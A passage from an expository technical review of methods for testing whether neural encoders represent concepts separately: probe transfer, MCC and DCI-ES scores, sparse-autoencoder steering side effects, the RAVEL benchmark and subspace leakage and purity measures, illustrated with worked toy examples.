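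A low share is still a useful warning, because a probe is more likely to use a correlated nuisance variable when the concept's own coordinate is comparatively small.

High reverse R² scores are also inconclusive. With gender g and profession p as the factors, the mixed vector (p + g, p − g) is linear in them, so its reverse R² is 1 even though neither coordinate depends on gender alone. The single number g + 0.5p from the previous section also scores 1, although it does not allow a clean linear probe. The same can happen under superposition, for the reason Barin-Pacela and colleagues give.

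Scoring one concept at a time avoids this problem, since a reverse R² of 1 for gender alone would mean that z contains nothing else. However, spurious correlations can then inflate intermediate scores. In the invented biographies, gender and profession have a correlation of 0.6, so the encoder that keeps only profession has a reverse R² of 0.6² = 0.36 for gender, even though it encodes no gender features.

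### Moving the probe to a second condition

Forward and reverse R² both describe a single sample, in which the probe can use a nuisance variable in place of the concept. Transfer changes the nuisance and keeps the concept labels, so it tests more directly whether the probe ignores the nuisance block. By definition, a clean probe gives the same output before and after the nuisance changes.

In SVG-World, predictions from probes on DINOv3's mean-pooled patch features (the average of its vectors for small squares of the image) had an average correlation of 0.91 with the true positions in the style the probes were trained on and 0.65 in the other style. With random weights, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.23. Probes can therefore read some of the position information along directions that both styles share.

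The test is lenient in two ways. Kutluozen and colleagues subtract each style's own average from the features, which hides any nuisance effect that shifts all outputs equally. Errors of scale also don't affect correlation. On CLS features, where transfer correlations were 0.38 in one direction and 0.53 in the other, R² was only 0.16 and 0.31 even after they rescaled the outputs using data from the new style. Good transfer also doesn't have to come from training. The random version of CLIP transferred almost as well as the pretrained one, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.34.

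Under much stricter conditions, transfer does imply separation. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, consider probes trained on only some combinations of two-valued concepts. With gender and profession, a researcher might train on female nurses, male nurses and female surgeons, and test on male surgeons. Suppose the probes classify every combination correctly whichever permitted set they learned from, and always give the same probabilities. Uselis and colleagues prove that z must then be a sum of one vector per concept, so that

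z(male surgeon) = z(male nurse) + z(female surgeon) − z(female nurse),

and that the directions for changing different concepts must be orthogonal. The proof uses the convergence of gradient descent to the max-margin boundary. If the probabilities never depend on which examples were in the training set, every example must be a margin point, and a probe's output can't change when only the other concepts do. This is the orthogonal-subspace version of the assumption, at least for the concepts on the list.

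*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) shows that if two concepts have exactly additive representations, a linear classifier that has seen each value in two combinations can classify all the other combinations correctly.

Real encoders meet these conditions only partly. For the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, Uselis and colleagues found that sums of concept vectors explained 0.4 to 0.6 of the variance in the directions the probes used, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random encoder. Encoders for which the sums explained more of the variance also did better on unseen combinations of concepts. The average cosine between directions for different concepts was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 for the random encoder, so high dimensionality alone does not explain why the directions are nearly orthogonal.

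A failed transfer is harder to interpret, because the probe or the encoder may be at fault. Let g be the concept, +1 or −1, and compare two encoders:

- **Separate:** z = (g, 2m), where the nuisance m equals g throughout the first condition and −g throughout the second.
- **Entangled:** z = (gc, c), where c is +1 in the first condition and −1 in the second.

On the separate encoder, the max-margin probe trained in the first condition has weights proportional to (1, 2). Its output is 5g in the first condition and −3g in the second, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. On the entangled encoder, the probe learns the weights (1, 0), and its output changes from g to −g, so its accuracy also falls from 100% to 0%. Only the separate encoder has a linear probe that works in both conditions, though training did not find it. The entangled encoder has none because the concept's direction reverses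 with the condition.

Training a new probe on both conditions together distinguishes these two cases. On the separate encoder, the trained probe has weights (1, 0) and classifies every example correctly, while on the entangled encoder no linear probe can classify all four combinations correctly. Success on the pooled data still would not prove separation, because a linear probe can also succeed on the encoder g + 0.5p, which mixes g and p.

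For SVG-World, the fall from 0.91 to 0.65 could come from the probe or from DINOv3's representation. An ordinary spurious correlation is unlikely because the positions are independent of one another and of every other factor. But a probe learns to cancel only the nuisance variation in its training data, so one trained on drawings in one style does not learn to cancel variation that appears only in the other. DINOv3 might also represent position along partly different directions in the two styles, in which case a probe trained on one style would fail on the other even if it had learned the first style's directions correctly.

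## Testing separation with several concepts and with interventions

A researcher can learn more from examples that have labels for several concepts than from a change of drawing style, because each concept then serves as a known nuisance for the others. Intervening on the network also shows whether one concept can change without the rest. The procedure has four steps:

1. Label every example for several concepts, such as tense and sentiment.
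2. Vary how strongly two of the concepts correlate in the training data, but keep all the concepts independent in the test data.
3. Test each probe on every concept, not only its own.
4. Change one concept's feature inside the network and measure the effect on every concept.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) carried out all four steps in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They wrote a grammar to generate random English sentences, 382,459 for training and 1,007 for testing. Each sentence has labels for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). In the main experiments, they increased the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain in the training data step by step. The encoders were two open language models with frozen weights, Pythia-70M (roughly 70 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B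 (roughly 2 billion).

### Testing every probe on every concept

Mueller and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each value of each concept, such as "past tense", on the models' middle layers. The probes were almost perfectly accurate on their own values and no better than chance on the values of other concepts.

Chance accuracy on the other concepts does not prove that a probe measures only its target concept. On a balanced test set, a gender probe on the earlier encoder g + 0.5p, which mixes gender and profession, would predict profession at chance, even though its output has a correlation of 0.45 with profession. Reporting correlations as well as accuracies would reveal the problem.

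### Matching features to concepts

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) can be computed for any list of features derived from an input, such as the coordinates of z or the outputs of several probes. The researcher finds the feature that correlates most strongly with each concept, whether positively or negatively, and averages the absolute values of these correlations across concepts. Some versions do not let two concepts share a feature. When a concept has more than two values, Mueller and colleagues treat each value as a yes-or-no concept and average over the values before averaging across concepts.

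An MCC of 1 means that every concept has a feature that is a rescaled copy of it. The mixed vector (p + g, p − g) has an MCC of 0.71 when gender and profession are independent, although a linear probe can recover both perfectly. A low MCC therefore shows that individual features do not match the concepts, but the vector as a whole may still encode those concepts.

MCC can also be misleadingly high. If gender and profession correlate at 0.6, as in the invented biographies, the mixed feature p + g correlates at 0.89 with each of them. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) prove that the MCC of a linearly mixed encoder approaches 1 as the correlation between the concepts approaches 1. They also obtained an MCC of 0.83 from pure noise, with half as many features as examples and as many concepts as features. Mueller and colleagues largely avoid both problems by choosing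 each concept's feature on the training data and measuring its correlation on the independent test data. There, p + g would score 0.71 again, and a noise feature would score close to zero.

Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, describe a more detailed set of scores. They start from a matrix R, in which R_ij is the share of importance that a trained classifier gives feature i when predicting concept j. Each column sums to 1. Here is an invented matrix for four features and two concepts:

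| Feature | Importance for gender | Importance for profession | Disentanglement D_i | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.375 |

**Disentanglement** measures whether each feature matters for only one concept. Dividing row i by its sum gives proportions P_ij, and

D_i = 1 + Σⱼ P_ij log_K P_ij,

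where K is the number of concepts and 0 log 0 counts as 0. The score is 1 for a feature that matters for one concept and 0 for a feature that matters equally for all of them. The overall score is an average in which each feature's weight is its row sum divided by K. In the example, only feature 3 serves both concepts, so D = 0.75.

**Completeness** measures whether each concept depends on only one feature. With L features,

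C_j = 1 + Σᵢ R_ij log_L R_ij,

and the overall score is the average over concepts. Gender depends on three features and scores 0.25, while profession scores 0.59, so C = 0.42.

**Informativeness** is how accurately a classifier can predict the concepts from all the features together. **Explicitness** is high when a simple classifier predicts them about as well as a complex one, and Eastwood and colleagues compute it from the area under a curve of prediction error against classifier complexity. (The S in the name stands for size, the number of concepts divided by the number of features.)

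On the mixed vector (p + g, p − g), a linear classifier gives the two coordinates equal importance for each concept, so disentanglement and completeness are 0. Informativeness and explicitness are 1, because even the simplest classifier recovers both concepts perfectly. Disentanglement and completeness depend on the choice of axes, as the strictest version of the assumption does. A representation can have low completeness and still satisfy that version, because a single concept can occupy a block of many coordinates.

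Having many more features than concepts can inflate the disentanglement score. For one type of linearly mixed encoder, Joshi and colleagues found that the score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 features per concept to about 0.80 with 10, even though the encoder was equally mixed throughout.

### Sparse autoencoders

Mueller and colleagues mainly applied these scores to sparse autoencoders, which replace the coordinates of z with a longer list of features. Researchers train them without concept labels, in the hope that each feature will correspond to one concept. A standard sparse autoencoder computes features f from z and then reconstructs z from them:

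f = ReLU(W_enc z + b_enc), ẑ = W_dec f + b_dec.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between z and ẑ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero for any input. The reconstruction ẑ is a constant plus the sum of the columns of W_dec, each multiplied by its feature's value. Each feature therefore has a reading direction, its row of W_enc, and a changing direction, its column of W_dec.

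Mueller and colleagues compared this design with three others. Top-K autoencoders keep a fixed number of the largest features, here 128, and set the rest to zero. SpADE autoencoders compute features from the distance between z and a set of learned points, which suits concepts that a flat boundary cannot separate. Sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs) are trained to represent the difference between the vectors of two texts as changes in a few concepts. The comparison also included autoencoders that other researchers had trained on large collections of ordinary text.

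Probes generally had a much higher MCC than the autoencoders, as expected, since they use labels. Their MCC held steady up to a training correlation of about 0.5 and then declined, and at around 0.9 it was no longer higher than the autoencoders'. The MCC of SSAEs started lower but held steady even when the correlation was complete. The autoencoders trained on ordinary text did about as well as the best of those trained on the generated sentences.

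All the autoencoders scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness but low on completeness. Most features therefore responded to one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. When the number of features a probe could use was limited, adding more typically helped little after about ten.

The raw coordinates of the models' vectors scored worse on disentanglement than the autoencoder features. Linear probes on the same raw vectors were almost perfectly accurate, so the lower scores come from the choice of axes, not from missing information about the concepts. The inflation that Joshi and colleagues describe may also have raised the autoencoders' scores, since the autoencoders have far more features than the dataset has concepts. It probably does not explain the whole difference, because the raw vectors also have many more coordinates than there are concepts.

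### Steering one feature and measuring the others

High disentanglement suggests that changing a concept's feature should leave the other concepts alone. To test this, Mueller and colleagues took the feature that correlated best with each concept value and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. They added back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, so for a standard autoencoder the intervention replaces z with

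z + (5mᵢ − fᵢ)dᵢ,

where fᵢ is the feature's current value, mᵢ is its highest training value and dᵢ is its column of W_dec. They then used new probes on the model's final layer to measure how much the log-odds of each concept value had changed.

They summarise the changes with two ratios:

- **Selectivity** belongs to a feature. It is the size of the feature's effect on its own concept, divided by the sum of its effects on other concepts.
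- **Independence** belongs to a concept. It is the size of the effect of the concept's own feature, divided by the sum of the effects that other concepts' features have on it.

An invented example with two features shows how they work:

| Feature steered | Change in gender log-odds | Change in profession log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Gender feature | 2 | 1 |
| Profession feature | 0.5 | 2 |
| Both | 2.5 | 3 |

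The gender feature has a selectivity of 2/1 = 2, and gender has an independence of 2/0.5 = 4. Both ratios can exceed 1 because their denominators leave out the effect on the target. In the results below, the first number is the mean and the number in brackets is the best case.

| Autoencoder | Training correlation | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Gemma | Selectivity, Gemma |
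|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| Standard (ReLU) | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
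| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Steering usually moved the intended concept in the intended direction, but it also moved unrelated ones. The selectivity score divides the target's movement by the summed movement of seven to nine values of other concepts, so it can be below 1 even when the target moved more than any of them. On average, each unrelated value moved about half as much as the target for a feature with a selectivity of 0.25, and about 15% as much for one with a selectivity of 0.84.

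A stronger correlation in the training data did not consistently make steering less selective. For Top-K autoencoders, mean selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53 on Pythia but rose from 0.45 to 0.67 on Gemma. Spurious correlation between sentiment and domain therefore does not seem to be the main cause of the side effects.

Another possible cause is that the features that detect a concept are the wrong ones to steer. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that features whose activations match a concept in the input are relatively ineffective for steering, and that features whose effect on the output matches the concept work much better. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with features chosen for their estimated effect on the final-layer probe. The effects were larger, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower.

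Steering a single feature may also work poorly when a concept is spread over several features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that combining similar features improves steering, but steering the target better does not necessarily reduce side effects. Sparsity does seem to reduce side effects. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) compared sparse autoencoders with otherwise identical ones whose penalty does not favour sparsity. Across three language models, the non-sparse versions moved untargeted classes up to 4.9 times as far while reaching the target about equally well.

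### Why effects can add without being selective

Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once and compared the combined effect with the sum of the features' separate effects. The combined effect matched the sum almost exactly, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00 for every autoencoder, model and training correlation they reported. They call features with this property disjoint and conclude that interactions between features do not explain the side effects.

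In the invented example, steering both features changes gender by 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 and profession by 1 + 2 = 3. The effects add perfectly, yet each feature still moves both concepts. More generally, suppose the final log-odds of concept j respond linearly to changes in z, with weights u_j. If steering adds a multiple a of direction d₁ and a multiple b of direction d₂, the log-odds change by

u_j·(ad₁ + bd₂) = a(u_j·d₁) + b(u_j·d₂).

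This equation holds for any two directions, even nearly identical ones. Steering along d₁ is selective only if u_j·d₁ = 0 for every concept j ≠ 1, which is a much stronger condition.

Additivity is weak evidence about whether the features occupy separate parts of z. The autoencoder's decoder is linear, so the two changes to z always add exactly, and the experiment mainly tests whether the later layers respond linearly. It may not test even that for SSAEs, because Mueller and colleagues trained them on the final layer, where the measuring probes are also linear. Additivity then seems to follow from the linearity of the decoder and probes alone.

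The results bear on different versions of the assumption:

- High disentanglement scores concern separate coordinates, but in the autoencoder's features rather than in z. Because those features are nonlinear functions of z, they are closer to evidence for the loosest version, in which only nonlinear functions separate the concepts.
- The probes' accuracy is consistent with complementary subspaces, but it cannot establish them, as the encoder g + 0.5p shows.
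- Low selectivity shows that the autoencoders' changing directions are not clean. Complementary subspaces could still exist along directions that the autoencoders did not find.

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) shows how an autoencoder can recover concepts linearly but still steer them poorly. If it recovers changes in the concepts only up to an invertible matrix L, its kth steering vector changes concept j by L_jk. Each vector can then change every concept, even though applying the inverse of L would separate the concepts perfectly. Finding that inverse requires, for each concept, pairs of examples that differ only in that concept.

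The side effects might also arise after the intervention, if later layers mix concepts that were separate in the middle of the model. The final-layer probes could also be the source. Mueller and colleagues checked that these probes were accurate on their own concepts and at chance on others, but a probe that responds weakly to another concept can pass that check. Measuring the model's word choices would avoid this problem. Mueller and colleagues did print a few sample continuations, in which steering Gemma-2-2B towards science turned the opening of a fairy tale into a story about a girl with congenital heart disease.

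The experiment used two small models, four categorical concepts and generated sentences. The poor selectivity is more striking in such a simple setting, but the scores may not carry over to larger models or ordinary text. Setting a feature to five times its maximum may also put the model into states that no real text produces. Scores for random directions of the same length would show how much of the side effect is due to the size of the change. The experiment steered only along the autoencoders' directions, so it does not measure how selectively a probe's direction would steer.

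### Swapping one attribute between two prompts

An earlier benchmark, *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), measured side effects in the model's own answers. It tested whether methods could isolate individual facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations in Llama2-7B. For a city, these facts include its country, language and continent.

Suppose a method proposes a feature for "continent". The researcher runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of", but replaces that feature's value with the one it takes in a sentence about Tokyo. If the feature encodes the continent, the answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". The researcher then makes the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French".

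The Cause score is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes as intended. The Iso score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same, and the Disentangle score is the average of the two. Huang and colleagues tested generalisation to new entities and to new prompts:

| How the method finds the feature | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the whole vector | 40.5% | 39.5% |
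| Principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Linear probe trained adversarially | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Subspace trained to change the target | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Subspace trained to change the target and preserve the rest | 60.1% | 65.6% |

An intervention that changed nothing would score about 50%, because it would preserve every other attribute and never change the target. Compared with this baseline, the sparse autoencoder and the linear probe isolated almost nothing, and even the best method was only moderately successful. The two best methods used distributed alignment search, which learns directly from the outcomes of interventions.

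All five supervised methods in the comparison struggled to separate country from language and latitude from longitude, but language could be separated from continent. Separation also improved with depth, with the Iso score for the best method's country feature rising from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

RAVEL improves on the steering test of Mueller and colleagues by measuring effects in the model's answers and inserting values that real inputs produce. Its weakness is that some attributes cannot vary independently. A city's country determines its continent, so a model that updates both when the country is changed may be reasoning correctly, but its Iso score still falls. Mueller and colleagues avoid this problem because their grammar can combine any values of the four concepts.

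### Subspaces that are readable and subspaces that are separate

Both of these tests need a model whose output can show the effect of an intervention. Naowarat and colleagues developed a test that works on any encoder, using only probes. It makes explicit that a subspace can contain a concept without being separate from other concepts, and the reverse. They estimate a subspace for one concept on one set of data, train probes on a second and test them on a third. Four measures describe the subspace:

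- **Retention:** how accurately a probe reads the concept inside the subspace.
- **Leakage:** how accurately a probe reads the concept from what remains after deleting the subspace.
- **Purity:** the error rate of a probe that tries to read another concept inside the subspace.
- **Interference:** the error rate of a probe that tries to read the other concept after the deletion.

A good subspace has high retention and purity, and low leakage and interference. The table shows results for BERT's vectors for the biographies from De-Arteaga and colleagues. The ideal values depend on what a probe can read from the full vector and on the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

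| Subspace | Estimated with | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Logistic regression | 99.3% | 98.7% | 70.0% | 25.5% |
| Gender | LEACE | 99.3% | 58.6% | 70.0% | 26.5% |
| Gender | Ideal | 99.1% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 25.3% |
| Profession | Logistic regression | 77.7% | 63.8% | 13.5% | 0.8% |
| Profession | LEACE | 76.0% | 30.0% | 26.6% | 15.1% |
| Profession | Ideal | 74.7% | 30.0% | 46.5% | 0.9% |

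The gender subspace looks separate from profession with either method, but LEACE's profession subspace does not look separate from gender. A probe can predict gender from that subspace with 73.4% accuracy, and deleting it raises the error on gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. Naowarat and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to size, since a single gender direction can hold little information about 28 professions. Researchers should therefore test separation both ways.

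Profession and gender are correlated in these biographies, so poor purity does not by itself show that the encoder mixes the concepts. A test set with independent concepts, like the one Mueller and colleagues used, would make purity easier to interpret.

Naowarat and colleagues then studied HuBERT, a speech model, with phones (the individual sounds of speech) and speaker identity as the two concepts. They estimated the speaker subspace from 40 people and tested it on 40 others. With LEACE, the phone subspace had a retention of 82.6%, compared with 87.8% for the full vector. The speaker subspace had a retention of only 48.9%, compared with 79.9% for the full vector, and a leakage of 54.4%. But it was almost completely separate from phones. A probe inside it identified 11.7% of phones, compared with 7.8% for guessing, and deleting it lowered phone accuracy only from 87.8% to 87.5%.

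Much of the difficulty lay in generalising to new speakers. When Naowarat and colleagues estimated the subspace from the same people they tested, both containment and separation were nearly ideal. Estimating it from 1,172 other people helped with new speakers, but leakage was still 39.7% with a 40-dimensional subspace. Enlarging the subspace to 500 of the vector's 768 dimensions cut leakage to 6.9%, but a probe using only the subspace then misidentified only 30.2% of phones. At 700 dimensions, leakage fell to 3.7%, but deleting the subspace raised the phone error to 36.6%.
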